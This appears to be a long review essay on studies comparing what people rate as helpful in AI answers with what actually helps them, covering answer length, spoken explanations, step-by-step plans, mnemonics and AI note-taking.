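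For example, the question in one item is whether a statement about free speech assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. According to GPT-5's analysis, the assumption isn't necessary because the statement is about the present. If the conclusion then reads "Yes, the assumption is necessary", a careful reader can catch the error without knowing anything about democracy, because the conclusion contradicts the analysis.

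The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words. Friedman and colleagues divided them by length into short, medium and long thirds, then estimated the probability that a participant would correctly judge a response from each third. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| AI response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 79% (54–93%) |

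Guessing would catch half of the errors. With short and long responses, people caught far fewer, so they were following the AI's conclusion even when its reasoning supported the opposite one. With medium responses, they did about as well as guessing. The researchers call medium length a potential "sweet spot" and suggest that developers limit answer length unless users ask for more detail.

The evidence that medium-length responses do best is weak. A rough calculation from the intervals, treating the groups as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for medium against short responses and about 0.07 for medium against long ones. The second comparison, which is the one that would justify a warning against long answers, misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. However, the researchers predicted that medium length would do best, so luck is a less likely explanation than if they had noticed the pattern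 afterwards.

A bigger problem is that the study has only seven wrong responses, two or three at each of the three lengths. No item appeared at more than one length, so any difference between lengths is also a difference between questions. If the medium-length errors were on easy questions, the table would look the same even if length had no effect. The statistical model allows some questions to be harder than others, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate difficulty from length. Recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this, because they would judge the same seven errors. The study therefore falls short of a random-length design, although it measures an outcome.

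The planted errors also differed from the mistakes models make on their own, where the reasoning often supports the wrong conclusion and leaves the reader no contradiction to find. Friedman and colleagues did not record reading time either, so they can't tell whether people missed errors in the long responses because of tiredness, skimming or something else.

Medium-length explanations could plausibly be best for catching errors, because a very short one gives readers little text in which to notice a contradiction, and a long one can separate the contradictory statements by several paragraphs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that a contradiction in an AI answer may have little effect if the answer is so long and complex that people don't notice it. But 150 words is not very long, and the study contains no evidence about the answers of several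 hundred words that assistants often give.

### Reading an explanation and hearing it

A much larger experiment found that the effect of length can depend on whether people read the explanation or listen to it. For *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a system that answers factual questions by picking a few words from Wikipedia. The system wrote no explanations of its own. Participants saw or heard a question and the system's answer, then accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers chose questions so that exactly half of the answers were right. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer didn't change their pay.

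The study had seven groups of 75 people. Some heard only the answer, and some heard it with the system's confidence as a percentage. Others also got evidence, either the one Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer or the whole passage of about 100 words around it. Because the longer version included the shorter one word for word, this is a cleaner test of length than asking a model to write two explanations.

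Listeners judged answers less accurately when they heard the whole passage (70.4% correct) than when they heard one sentence (75.6%, p < 0.01). The passage took 30 to 40 seconds to play and the sentence about 15. Listeners who heard the passage did not do detectably better than those who got only the confidence percentage (68.1%). People who read on a screen judged 77.6% of answers correctly with the passage and 74.7% with the sentence. González and colleagues describe this as an improvement, but they report it only as p < 0.4, so it could easily be chance.

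The difference between the two groups makes sense. A cook reading the 300-word answer about cake pans can skip to the note on glass and go back to it later. If a voice assistant reads the answer aloud while she greases the pan, she has to wait for the note and remember it. Length doesn't explain all of the difficulty, though. The researchers also wrote summaries that fit more of the passage into about 15 seconds. Listeners who heard these were right 71.3% of the time, not significantly more than with the confidence percentage. They were also more likely than people who heard the plain sentence of the same duration to call what they heard long.

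This experiment also collected ratings, which can be compared with outcomes, at least between groups. In every group that got a confidence percentage or an explanation, at least 80% of people said the responses had helped them decide, with little difference between those groups. Listeners therefore found the long passage about as helpful as the single sentence, even though they made more mistakes with it. But nearly 65% of listeners thought the long passage was too long, while over 85% of readers thought the same text was the right length. In written comments, 78% of the people who heard the passage asked for something shorter. This suggests that asking people whether an answer was too long can reveal a problem they don't report when asked whether it helped.

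Some people also accepted wrong answers when the longer evidence contained the right one. In one example, the system answered 30 when asked how many baseball teams are in the National League. The evidence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" but went on to include the American League and give the total for each league as 15. Many participants accepted 30. González and colleagues attributed 30% to 35% of errors to this kind of overlap between the words of the question and the evidence. Most of the other errors involved evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question.

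Between 10% and 35% of the participants who left useful comments, depending on the group, wanted the system to give more information or alternative answers only when it was unsure.

### An AI explanation or the sources themselves

Sometimes the longer text is the source the AI drew its answer from. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared source passages with AI explanations. In July and August 2023, they asked 80 people to decide whether claims that others had written to be hard to check were true or false. One group saw only the claim, a second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claim and a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5 gave a verdict and explained it.

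People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with the AI explanation, which gave them a verdict. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 with the explanation. The ten paragraphs averaged 188 words each, so reading them all at 240 words a minute would take almost eight minutes. People clearly skimmed them, with the help of highlighted keywords.

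The averages don't show the large difference between claims the AI got right and claims it got wrong. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI explanation was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
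| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it relied on it too much and did worse than people who had no help. On these figures, people make more correct judgments with the explanation if the AI is right on more than about 70% of claims, and with the paragraphs if it is right on fewer. A more accurate model would increase the explanation's average advantage. But someone reading an AI answer in 2026 may be no better protected against its rare mistakes than the participants were in 2023.

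Giving people more text didn't solve the problem. In one condition, GPT-3.5 wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. Where the single explanation had been wrong, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%, but it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% on the other claims, which were more numerous. The model could argue convincingly for the wrong side, in one case by inventing a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings. When people saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, they took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than with either one alone.

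The comparison did not isolate the effect of length, because the Wikipedia paragraphs were longer than the explanation but also came from a different author and contained no verdict for people to copy. Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw only four or five claims on which GPT-3.5 was wrong, so the figures in the right-hand column are rough. Si and colleagues also found that people who read the paragraphs reported more confidence than those who read the explanation, both when they were right and when they were wrong. This resembles the effect of longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

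Explanations sometimes helped people catch the AI's mistakes. When participants who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). One claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers could not have seen this contradiction if GPT-3.5 had answered only "false".

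*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* later found the same two-sided effect. The study compared AI answers with and without explanations, so it concerns the presence of an explanation more than its length. Participants who saw an explanation gave the same answer as the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also more confident, rated the response more highly and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete".

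### What a better test would vary

In a better test, researchers would write each response at several lengths and assign them at random, so that some people see a given error in 50 words and others see it in 150 or 500. Friedman and colleagues propose something similar, with versions of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. The test would include several kinds of error, since a conclusion that contradicts its own reasoning is easier to catch than a wrong date in an otherwise sound paragraph. Researchers would also record reading time and include people who answer without AI. They would ask participants which version they preferred before revealing whether it was right, so that they could compare ratings with results.

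Such a study would have to be fairly large. By the standard calculation, researchers would need about 65 independent judgments at each length to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 54% from one of 31%. Distinguishing 50% from 40% would take nearly 400. Judgments of the same item are not independent, so the researchers would need dozens of different errors as well as more people.

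Several of the same researchers at the software company SAP have designed a follow-up study of length. It serves as the example in *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for running experiments with live AI models. Participants will work with an AI on questions about a product requirements document, which sets out what a planned product should do. Each will get short, medium or long replies, in language meant for either developers or laypeople. They will rate how useful the replies are and how much mental effort they take, then answer questions testing recall and comprehension. The researchers had not begun collecting data when they presented the plan in July 2026.

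This design fixes the main weakness of the earlier study because the researchers set the length themselves instead of sorting responses afterwards. It also collects ratings and outcomes from the same people. Varying the language separately is useful because a long reply full of technical terms may fail for reasons unrelated to its length. But length and language are hard to separate completely. Explaining a technical term to a layperson takes extra words, so a short reply in plain language may have to leave something out.

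The plan as described measures what people understand and remember, but doesn't include planted errors. Those would be difficult to add because a live model writes a new reply for each participant, and every participant would need to see the same mistake.

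## Step-by-step plans: the preferred plan against the plan that works

In Planorama, a study by Balepur and colleagues, people vote on two plans written by AI models released in 2024, then use one of them. Each plan is a short list of steps that tells the user what to work out without giving the solution. The votes predicted which plan worked barely better than chance. The measurements are noisy, though, so the true link between votes and success could be stronger than the published figures suggest.

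### A vote, then a random plan

The researchers took 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions from public test sets. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong when it had to answer without any working, then rewrote ambiguous questions and corrected wrong answers in the test sets. For each question, one of four models wrote two plans. For the question "Where was the first tsar born?", the first step might be "Find the first tsar". The researchers told the models not to reveal the answer to any step, so users couldn't succeed by copying.

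Participants voted for the plan that they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The software then assigned one of the plans at random and showed it one step at a time. Participants had a calculator for maths and a Wikipedia search for trivia. Anyone whose final answer was wrong could keep trying until the 180-second limit, but only the first attempt counted towards accuracy.

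Participants earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the twelve most accurate and fastest each got another $50. This gave them a reason to want a plan that worked. But anyone who noticed that the assignment was random had little reason to vote carefully.

Two thirds of the participants voted. The rest could switch plans partway through, but few did. The two groups had similar accuracy and speed, so voting doesn't seem to have changed how well people worked. The comparison with having no AI plan is weaker evidence, because the people who worked without one had chosen to write their own.

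### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody can try both plans for a question, since the first attempt gives away the answer. Different people therefore test each plan, and item response theory has to correct for differences in their skill. In its formula, an "item" is a question together with one of its plans:

$$P(\text{user } j \text{ gets item } i \text{ right})=\sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)\big)$$

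Here $\theta_j$ is the user's skill, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply the chance of success changes with skill.

Suppose plan A has a difficulty of 0, plan B has a difficulty of 1, and $\gamma$ is 1 for both. Ann has a skill of 1 and Bob has a skill of 0. With plan A, Ann would succeed 73% of the time and Bob 50%. With plan B, Ann would succeed 50% of the time and Bob 27%. If people like Ann happen to get plan B and people like Bob get plan A, both plans have a success rate of 50% and look equally good. But Ann's and Bob's results on other questions show that Ann is more skilled, which makes it possible to calculate that plan B lowered her success rate.

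The difficulty score combines accuracy with speed, which could hide a link between votes and accuracy. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with accuracy alone, time alone and simple averages, and votes still predicted the better plan poorly.

### How often votes matched results

Balepur and colleagues compared the users' majority vote with several other ways of choosing a plan. They asked GPT-4o which plan would help a person more, and counted a tie if its choice changed with the order of the plans. They also scored the plans with six reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark. They then had a GPT-4o agent, a program that uses tools to carry out steps, follow each plan, and recorded which plan it did better with. In the table, a tie counts as half a match.

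| Way of choosing a plan | Match with users' votes, maths | Match with users' votes, trivia | Match with what helped users, maths | Match with what helped users, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' majority vote | – | – | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.3% | 68.7% | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models, range | 53.3–66.7% | 59.7–66.3% | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's own results | 55.3% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 62.7% |

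In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. The agreement rates imply that the vote picked the more helpful plan in 152 pairs and was tied in 19. Over all 300 pairs, the agreement rate is 54%, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 48% to 60%. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12 if both measures follow a bell curve.

Balepur and colleagues point out that GPT-4o picked helpful plans slightly more often than users did, and suggest that a judge not involved in the task may be less biased. GPT-4o's lead was seven percentage points in maths and less than one in trivia, and both differences could easily be chance. They also describe every method in the table as close to random, but this slightly understates the agent's result in trivia, where a match of 62.7% over 150 pairs is very unlikely to be luck. Having a program try the trivia plans seems to have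 been at least somewhat informative about which one would help a person.

The researchers argue that reward models predict what people prefer better than what helps them. This is clearly true in trivia, where the models matched votes 63% of the time on average and helpfulness 52% of the time. In maths the averages were 58% and 56%, and only two of the six models matched votes more often than helpfulness. The six models also don't provide independent evidence, as they mostly agreed with one another on 75% to 90% of pairs, probably because they learned from similar data.

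Reward models did worst at predicting what helped the agent. They matched its results in 35% to 43% of pairs, so they tended to favour the plan the agent did worse with. A developer who trained a planner for AI agents on these scores could end up with worse plans.

### How much seven attempts can show

Dividing 4,388 attempts among 600 plans gives about seven each, although the paper's own summary lists averages of 9.0 for maths and 7.9 for trivia. Any of these is a small sample. Suppose one plan leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the other 80%, and seven people try each. The better plan will get more right answers in about 55% of comparisons, the two will tie in 27%, and the worse plan will get more in 17%. If the researchers break ties with a coin flip, they will identify the better plan about 69% of the time. Recording how long people take helps to break ties, but many pairs may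 differ by less than ten percentage points, which would make the better plan harder to identify.

Item response theory can't make up for having so few attempts. *The Elements of Item Response Theory* (2012), a study of astronomy students' misconceptions, cites advice that about 100 participants can be enough for questions marked right or wrong. Planorama had 126, but most of them never saw any given plan. The standard method also can't include items that everybody gets right, as *Evaluating Micro Parsons Problems as Exam Questions* (2024) explains in analysing programming exams. Balepur and colleagues could include them because they assumed in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. But if everyone succeeds with both plans, only the times can distinguish the plans. That would happen often, since if a plan works 85% of the time, seven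 people will all succeed with it about a third of the time.

The researchers ran their calculation five times from different starting points and got the same winner for each pair every time. The calculation is therefore consistent for these attempts, but seven other people might have produced a different winner.

Such errors push the agreement rate towards 50%. Let $q$ be the chance that the study correctly identified the better plan in a pair. If its errors have nothing to do with the votes, then

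$$A_{\text{observed}}-0.5=(2q-1)\,(A_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

If $q$ is 0.7, the observed rate of 54% implies a true rate of about 60%, and the top of the confidence interval implies about 74%. Given the table, votes could still be a moderately good guide to which plan helps, but they are very unlikely to be an excellent one.

The random assignment allows a better test. Someone who favours plan A is equally likely to get A or B, so the researchers can compare all the attempts in which people got the plan they had voted for with all the attempts in which they got the plan they had rejected. They don't have to decide which plan in each pair is better from only seven attempts, because pooling the attempts averages out the luck in individual ones.

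People were about as accurate and as fast with the plans they had rejected as with the ones they had favoured, so personalizing the plans to each user's votes would have gained little here. If about two thirds of the attempts came from voters, a difference of five points in accuracy would probably have shown up in either subject. This also answers the objection that different plans may suit different people, in which case a majority vote could be a poor guide even if each person knew what suited them.

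This test also has weaknesses. If the two plans for most questions work about equally well, even a voter who always picked the better one would gain little. Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair clearly outperformed the worse one, but sorting plans by their results would produce a gap even between equally good plans. If two plans both work 85% of the time and seven people try each, the luckier plan will lead by about 14 percentage points on average.

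People had also read both plans before they started, so someone given the plan she had rejected could remember the other one and follow it instead. That would make the two sets of results more alike. Having one group vote and a different group use the plans would avoid this, but researchers could then no longer compare a person's vote with her own result.

### Fewer steps

Planorama's users preferred shorter plans, whereas the raters that Chen and colleagues studied rewarded longer answers. The tasks may explain the difference. A person about to work against a timer will notice that every extra step takes time, while a rater only has to read the longer answer.

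To see what influenced people's votes, the researchers compared the plans in each pair on five features: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. They then estimated how each feature related to votes and to results when the others stayed the same. The table gives the weights for one extra step. Its rows use different scales, so only the signs and p-values can be compared between them.

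| Measure | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | −0.12 (p < 0.01) | −0.08 (p < 0.01) |
| What helped users | −0.01 (p = 0.92) | −0.20 (p = 0.02) |
| Preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models | +0.01 (p = 0.68) | +0.17 (p < 0.01) |
| What helped the agent | +0.01 (p = 0.91) | −0.19 (p = 0.02) |

In maths, −0.12 means that users would prefer a plan with one step fewer about 56% of the time, leaving ties aside. Balepur and colleagues call the preference for short plans a surface-level bias. That seems fair in maths, where the number of steps had no detectable link with success. In trivia, though, shorter plans did help, so the users' preference was in the right direction. Plans with fewer words per step also did better there (p = 0.02).

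In trivia, the reward models favoured plans with more steps, although shorter plans worked better for both people and the agent. This may partly explain why the models' preferences so often failed to match the agent's results. It can't explain the same mismatch in maths, where the number of steps had no detectable link to either the models' preferences or the agent's results.

Together, the five features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' votes. They explained 37% of the variation in the models' preferences in maths and 58% in trivia, but none of the variation in what helped users in maths and about 5% in trivia. The researchers conclude that simple features predict what looks helpful but not what helps. Some of this contrast must come from random noise in the measurements, which no feature can predict.

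The plans varied little in length. In one question, two sisters buy packs of 20 beads, one buying three packs and the other seven, and the user has to find how many more beads one of them has. The longer plan has five steps, and the first is to work out how many beads are in a pack, which the question already states. The shorter plan has three: count one sister's beads, count the other's, and subtract. The longer plan separated skilled users from less skilled ones more sharply, as longer maths plans tended to do. This suggests that extra steps are a bigger obstacle for people who already find the question hard, though the researchers based this on looking through examples.

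Both plans are short for AI answers. The researchers had told the models to make the plans fast to use, with brief descriptions and as few steps as possible, and the average plan had about three steps. Users also saw one step at a time, so they never had to search a page of text for the step they needed. The experiment therefore gives some evidence against adding an unnecessary fourth step, but little evidence about whether a page of explanation helps more than a paragraph.

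### When the popular plan fails

One maths question shows how a reasonable vote can go wrong. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-pointers. How many three-pointers does she average per game?

The plan that most users preferred uses the season's totals. Free throws make up 4 × 15 = 60 points and two-pointers 5 × 2 × 15 = 150, which leaves 135 points from three-pointers. That is 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game. The other plan starts with the average game. She scores 345 ÷ 15 = 23 points per game, of which 4 come from free throws and 10 from two-pointers. The remaining 9 points come from 3 three-pointers.

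Both plans are correct, but 30% of people who used the popular one got the answer right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that voters chose the familiar method, since people often learn to calculate an average by adding everything up before dividing. The less popular plan probably worked better because it divides by 15 at the start. After that the numbers are small, and there are fewer chances to make a mistake or forget that a total covers 15 games. Voters would have had to start the calculation to see this advantage.

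In trivia, the search tool often caused the trouble. One question was about notable works by the film-maker Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films", and everyone who used it succeeded. The more popular plan was to look for his "biggest box office hit", and only 67% of the people who used it succeeded. Five people searched for that phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which was a flop.

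Another question was which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. Most users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one of them tried it, the tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it got the answer. The longer plan worked better here, although shorter plans did better in trivia on average.

Polished presentation also misled people. In one maths pair, the first plan was neatly laid out as a series of calculations but led to a wrong answer. The second was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Every voter chose the first. They may have taken the harmless rounding step as a sign of carelessness.

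The researchers found these cases by reading all 129 pairs in which the vote and the result disagreed. They didn't report doing the same for the 152 pairs in which the vote was right. Familiar methods and neat layouts may be just as common in those pairs, in which case they wouldn't explain why votes fail. With so few attempts per plan, some of the 129 disagreements must also be due to luck. The examples show that a vote can fail for these reasons, but not how often it does.

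### Correct steps that people misapply

The researchers examined 100 failed attempts, by users and by the agent, using the plans that had helped least. In most, the user or agent carried out a correct step wrongly, so checking the plans for correctness would probably not have prevented these failures. The other categories were wrong steps, ambiguous steps, skipped steps, and slips such as copying a number incorrectly.

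One plan told the user to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the cost of each bracelet. The user multiplied six by two and got 12, but the name has seven letters. Nothing in the step is false, so a fact-checker would approve it, but a plan that asked the user to count the letters first might have prevented the error.

Some of these failures may have had nothing to do with the plan, though, since people miscount letters with good plans too. To show that the least helpful plans cause such errors, the researchers would also need to know how often people misapply steps from the most helpful ones.

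It can also be hard to tell whether a mistake came from the user or the plan. In one of the researchers' examples of user error, someone submitted 81.78 instead of 82, which the researchers attribute to a failure to round. But 81.78 also fits a question in the study about the average percentage of popcorn kernels that pop in three bags. The bags have 60 of 75 kernels popped (80%), 42 of 50 (84%) and 82 of 100 (82%), so the average is exactly 82% and needs no rounding. In one of the two plans for this question, however, the user divides all the popped kernels by all the kernels, which gives 184 ÷ 225, or 81.78%. If the slip came from this question, the user correctly followed a wrong plan. One case wouldn't overturn the general result, but it suggests that telling a bad step from a badly executed one takes judgment.

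### Other tasks and later studies

Maths and trivia questions suit this kind of study because researchers can check the answers, but using them also limits how far the results apply. An assistant today would normally just solve these problems, whereas Planorama's plans deliberately left out the answers. Someone planning a kitchen renovation has no correct answer to check the plan against, may care about more than speed, and can often tell partway through that a plan isn't working. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test other kinds of task, and they call for training models on what happens when people use an answer.

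The later paper *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found a weak link between how people rated an AI assistant and how far they got with recipes and DIY instructions. Ratings correlated at 0.26 with users' progress and at 0.24 with starting and completing the task. People who finished rated the assistant at 4.17 on average, those who started at 3.84, and those who never started at 3.05. The link was weak even though these people rated the assistant during real use and so had more to go on than Planorama's voters. Finishing is also a rough measure of success, because a person may give up on a recipe for lack of eggs, or finish it and dislike the result.

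Outside annotators didn't reproduce those users' ratings either. After reading the conversations, they agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time, and they gave lower scores. The researchers think the annotators applied stricter standards. The annotators' agreement with one another shows that they shared a standard, but it may differ from what the users cared about.

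AI judges can also miss what users notice. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, studied tools that write research reports tailored to a particular reader. They found nine kinds of error that their AI judges failed to detect, and they argue that progress on personalization requires testing with real users. The study concerns the quality of the reports more than what readers did with them, so it supports the doubts about AI judges raised in Planorama but doesn't repeat that paper's comparison of votes with results.

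People may also value a plan for reasons other than the result. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compared two modes of an AI agent for spreadsheets, one of which drafts a plan before it acts. Participants preferred the planning mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but thought their spreadsheets were about as good in either mode. The preference was stronger for creating a spreadsheet than for analysing one, where participants felt that planning distracted them from the task. Because participants judged their own spreadsheets, the study can't show whether the planning mode produced better work.

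People sometimes prefer something less useful even though they know what they are giving up, so the preference isn't always a mistaken prediction. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used a coding agent recognized that they understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot, but still preferred the agent.

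## Learning: what students rate as helpful against what they remember

A student eventually has to manage without the AI, so help that makes today's exercise easy may still teach little. Before Planorama, Balepur worked on a similar paired study, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), which compares students' ratings of AI-written memory aids for vocabulary with how quickly they learned the words. All the memory aids were short, so the study tests ratings but provides little evidence about length.

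### Flashcards, two kinds of rating and a count of turns

A keyword mnemonic links a new word to a simpler one that sounds like it. To remember "benevolent", a student might think of "benefit" and picture a kind boss who gives employees benefits. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 70B on 889 mnemonics from a website where users post their own, and called the result SMART. For each of 1,000 words from the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions, they had the model write five mnemonics and kept two that differed in wording.

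Students studied the words in a flashcard app until they had typed every definition correctly. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of the word's two mnemonics and asked the student to score it from 1 to 5. When a student got a word right, the app showed both and asked which would help them learn best. The researchers call these scores and votes "expressed" preferences. They also counted how many turns students needed to recall a word after seeing one of its mnemonics, and treated the mnemonic that took fewer turns as the "observed" preference.

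Over three months, 45 students supplied 2,684 "preferences", of which 2,082 are ratings in the usual sense (1,693 votes and 389 scores) and 602 are counts of turns. The researchers calculated how often the same mnemonic ranked higher on two measures, leaving out ties. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from the number of pairs.

| Measures compared | Pairs | Agreement rate | Rough 95% confidence interval |
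|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and scores | 80 | 67.5% | 57–78% |
| Scores and learning | 73 | 50.7% | 39–62% |
| Votes and learning | 59 | 40.7% | 28–53% |

Both intervals for learning include 50%, so the study did not show that ratings predict learning or that they mislead. A result at least as far from 50% as the 40.7% agreement rate would occur by chance about one time in five, so it is only weak evidence that students tended to vote for the worse mnemonic. Votes and scores agreed more often than chance, so students seem to have shared some idea of what a good mnemonic looks like, but that idea had no detectable link with how fast they learned.

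Noise could be hiding a real link, as in Planorama. Each pair of mnemonics had an average of 3.5 turn counts, or fewer than two per mnemonic. If that was enough to identify the better mnemonic 70% of the time, correcting for the errors, as for Planorama's plans, raises the top of the interval to about 80% for scores and 58% for votes. Scores could then be a fairly good guide to the better mnemonic, though the study was too small to confirm it, and votes would be a weak guide at best.

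The researchers report a clear gap between the winning mnemonics, which took 1.24 turns on average, and the losing ones, which took 2.13. But sorting the mnemonics into winners and losers by their results exaggerates the gap, as it did for Planorama's plans.

They also compared each score with the number of turns the same student needed and found a correlation of −0.06. It would have been strongly negative if students could tell which mnemonics would work for them, because high scores would go with few turns. If the calculation used all 389 scores, the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.04, which rules out a strong link in these data. But the number of turns is a coarse measure. At least half of the winning mnemonics took a single turn, which leaves little variation for a score to predict, and a simple correlation doesn't adjust for how hard the word was.

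Learning a word by the end of a session also differs from remembering it on exam day. The researchers call turns a proxy for short-term learning and suggest that later work measure long-term learning instead.

### One training signal from votes, scores and turns

The researchers wanted to train SMART to write better mnemonics, so they had to decide which one in each pair was better when the measures disagreed. They assumed that every mnemonic has a hidden effectiveness $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and that an effective mnemonic tends to get more votes, higher scores and faster recall. For recall, they used the formula for the number of attempts until a first success:

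$$P(t\text{ turns})=(1-p)^{t-1}\,p,\qquad p=\sigma(\alpha\theta+\beta)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of recalling the word on any one turn, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much that chance depends on effectiveness. A student with an 80% chance on each turn needs 1.25 turns on average, and one with a 50% chance needs 2. For votes, they used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows ties:

$$P(\text{vote for }A)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B+\tau}$$

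The values $p_A$ and $p_B$ depend on the effectiveness of the two mnemonics through another S-shaped curve, and $\tau$ sets how often people call a tie. A third formula links effectiveness to scores. A statistical program estimated every $\theta$ from all the records at once. DPO training then used the mnemonic with the higher estimate in each pair as the preferred one.

The merged signal mostly followed the votes, which outnumbered the counts of turns by almost three to one. When a pair had at least three votes, the merged winner was nearly always the one students had voted for. To study disagreements, the researchers had to add pairs with only two votes and make the estimates noisier, which raised the share of pairs with different winners to 20%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if learning regularly overrode ratings.

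The merged signal was more useful when the votes were tied or missing. Votes alone supplied 348 training pairs, and merging added 117 pairs with tied votes and 12 with no usable vote. GPT-4 compared the two models' mnemonics for 500 new words. It chose the model trained on the larger set in 28% of comparisons and the model trained on votes alone in 18%, and called the rest ties. When both models were trained on the same pairs, GPT-4 rated their mnemonics equally good.

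These comparisons don't measure learning. The researchers used GPT-4 as a judge because it agreed with website users' preferences on 80% of test pairs, so its verdicts stand in for ratings. Two memory researchers also assessed mnemonics for 50 words and found SMART's about as good as GPT-4's, though less vivid, and a professional writer's better than both. No students studied with the final model, so we don't know whether it helps anyone learn faster than the previous version.

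The researchers kept ratings in the training signal partly because training only on how many turns students took to learn a word would reward offensive mnemonics that work well. SMART wrote one that linked "obtuse" to "abuse" and compared a victim of abuse to a person who is slow to understand. A student who saw it learned the word in one turn, but it scored 1 out of 5 and got no votes. The student who flagged it warned that it could hurt people who had experienced abuse.

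This is a good reason to collect ratings, but less so to merge them with learning into one number. In a combined score, fast learning can partly make up for a low rating that should have ruled a mnemonic out. A developer could instead remove offensive mnemonics first, then rank the rest by how well people learn from them.

### Finished notes and short summaries

SMART's mnemonics all gave about the same amount of help, so they can't show whether fuller help teaches more. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) varied the amount in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*. Thirty University of Michigan students, who all said they found note-taking hard, watched three lectures on language models, each about nine minutes long. They received structured notes from GPT-4o every minute or two for one lecture, a short summary about every 15 seconds for another, and only a running transcript for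 the third. They could drag any of this text into their own notes or ignore it. The researchers balanced the order of the three kinds of help across students and checked the AI text for accuracy beforehand.

After each lecture, students answered five questions without their notes, then revised their answers with the notes open. The transcript scores in the table are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

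| Measure | Structured notes | Short summaries | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score without notes | 10.28 | 13.88 | 11.85 |
| Test score after revising with notes | 12.12 | 15.29 | 13.29 |
| Words in the student's finished notes | 301 | 170 | 144 |
| "Taking notes with AI enhanced my understanding" (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.23 | 4.43 |
| "Reading the AI notes enhanced my understanding" (1–7) | 5.23 | 4.83 | 4.23 |

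Students scored significantly higher with the short summaries than with either alternative, both before and after revising. With the structured notes, they had the most words on the page but the lowest scores, even when they could consult the notes during the test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that finished notes are harder to make sense of later because the student didn't write them. The scores give little support to this. Revising added 1.8 points with structured notes and 1.4 with either of the others, so students seem to have found the structured notes at least as useful for looking things up, though students with structured notes also had more points left to gain. Most of the gap was there before anyone opened their notes, which suggests that students with structured notes had taken in less during the lecture.

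Students' editing fits this explanation. They changed 40% of the summary pieces they put into their notes but only 8% of the pieces from the structured notes, and one student admitted to "zoning out" when the structured notes were available. Choosing and rewording a summary requires some thought about what the lecturer just said. Timing may also have mattered, since summaries appeared soon after the lecturer made a point, whereas the structured notes could come two minutes later.

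Length alone doesn't explain the ranking. When students had to answer from memory, they did better with the full lecture transcript, which was the longest text, than with the structured notes. The study is better evidence about how much work an AI should do than about how long its answers should be.

The researchers also slightly overstate their results when they report that students preferred the structured notes. Students rated the notes well above the transcript for quality, coverage, enjoyment and intention to use them again, but their ratings on these questions did not differ significantly between the notes and the short summaries. The ratings therefore show no clear preference for either the version that taught students most or the one that taught them least. Students' estimates of their own understanding were also mixed, slightly favoring the summaries on one question and the structured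 notes on the other.

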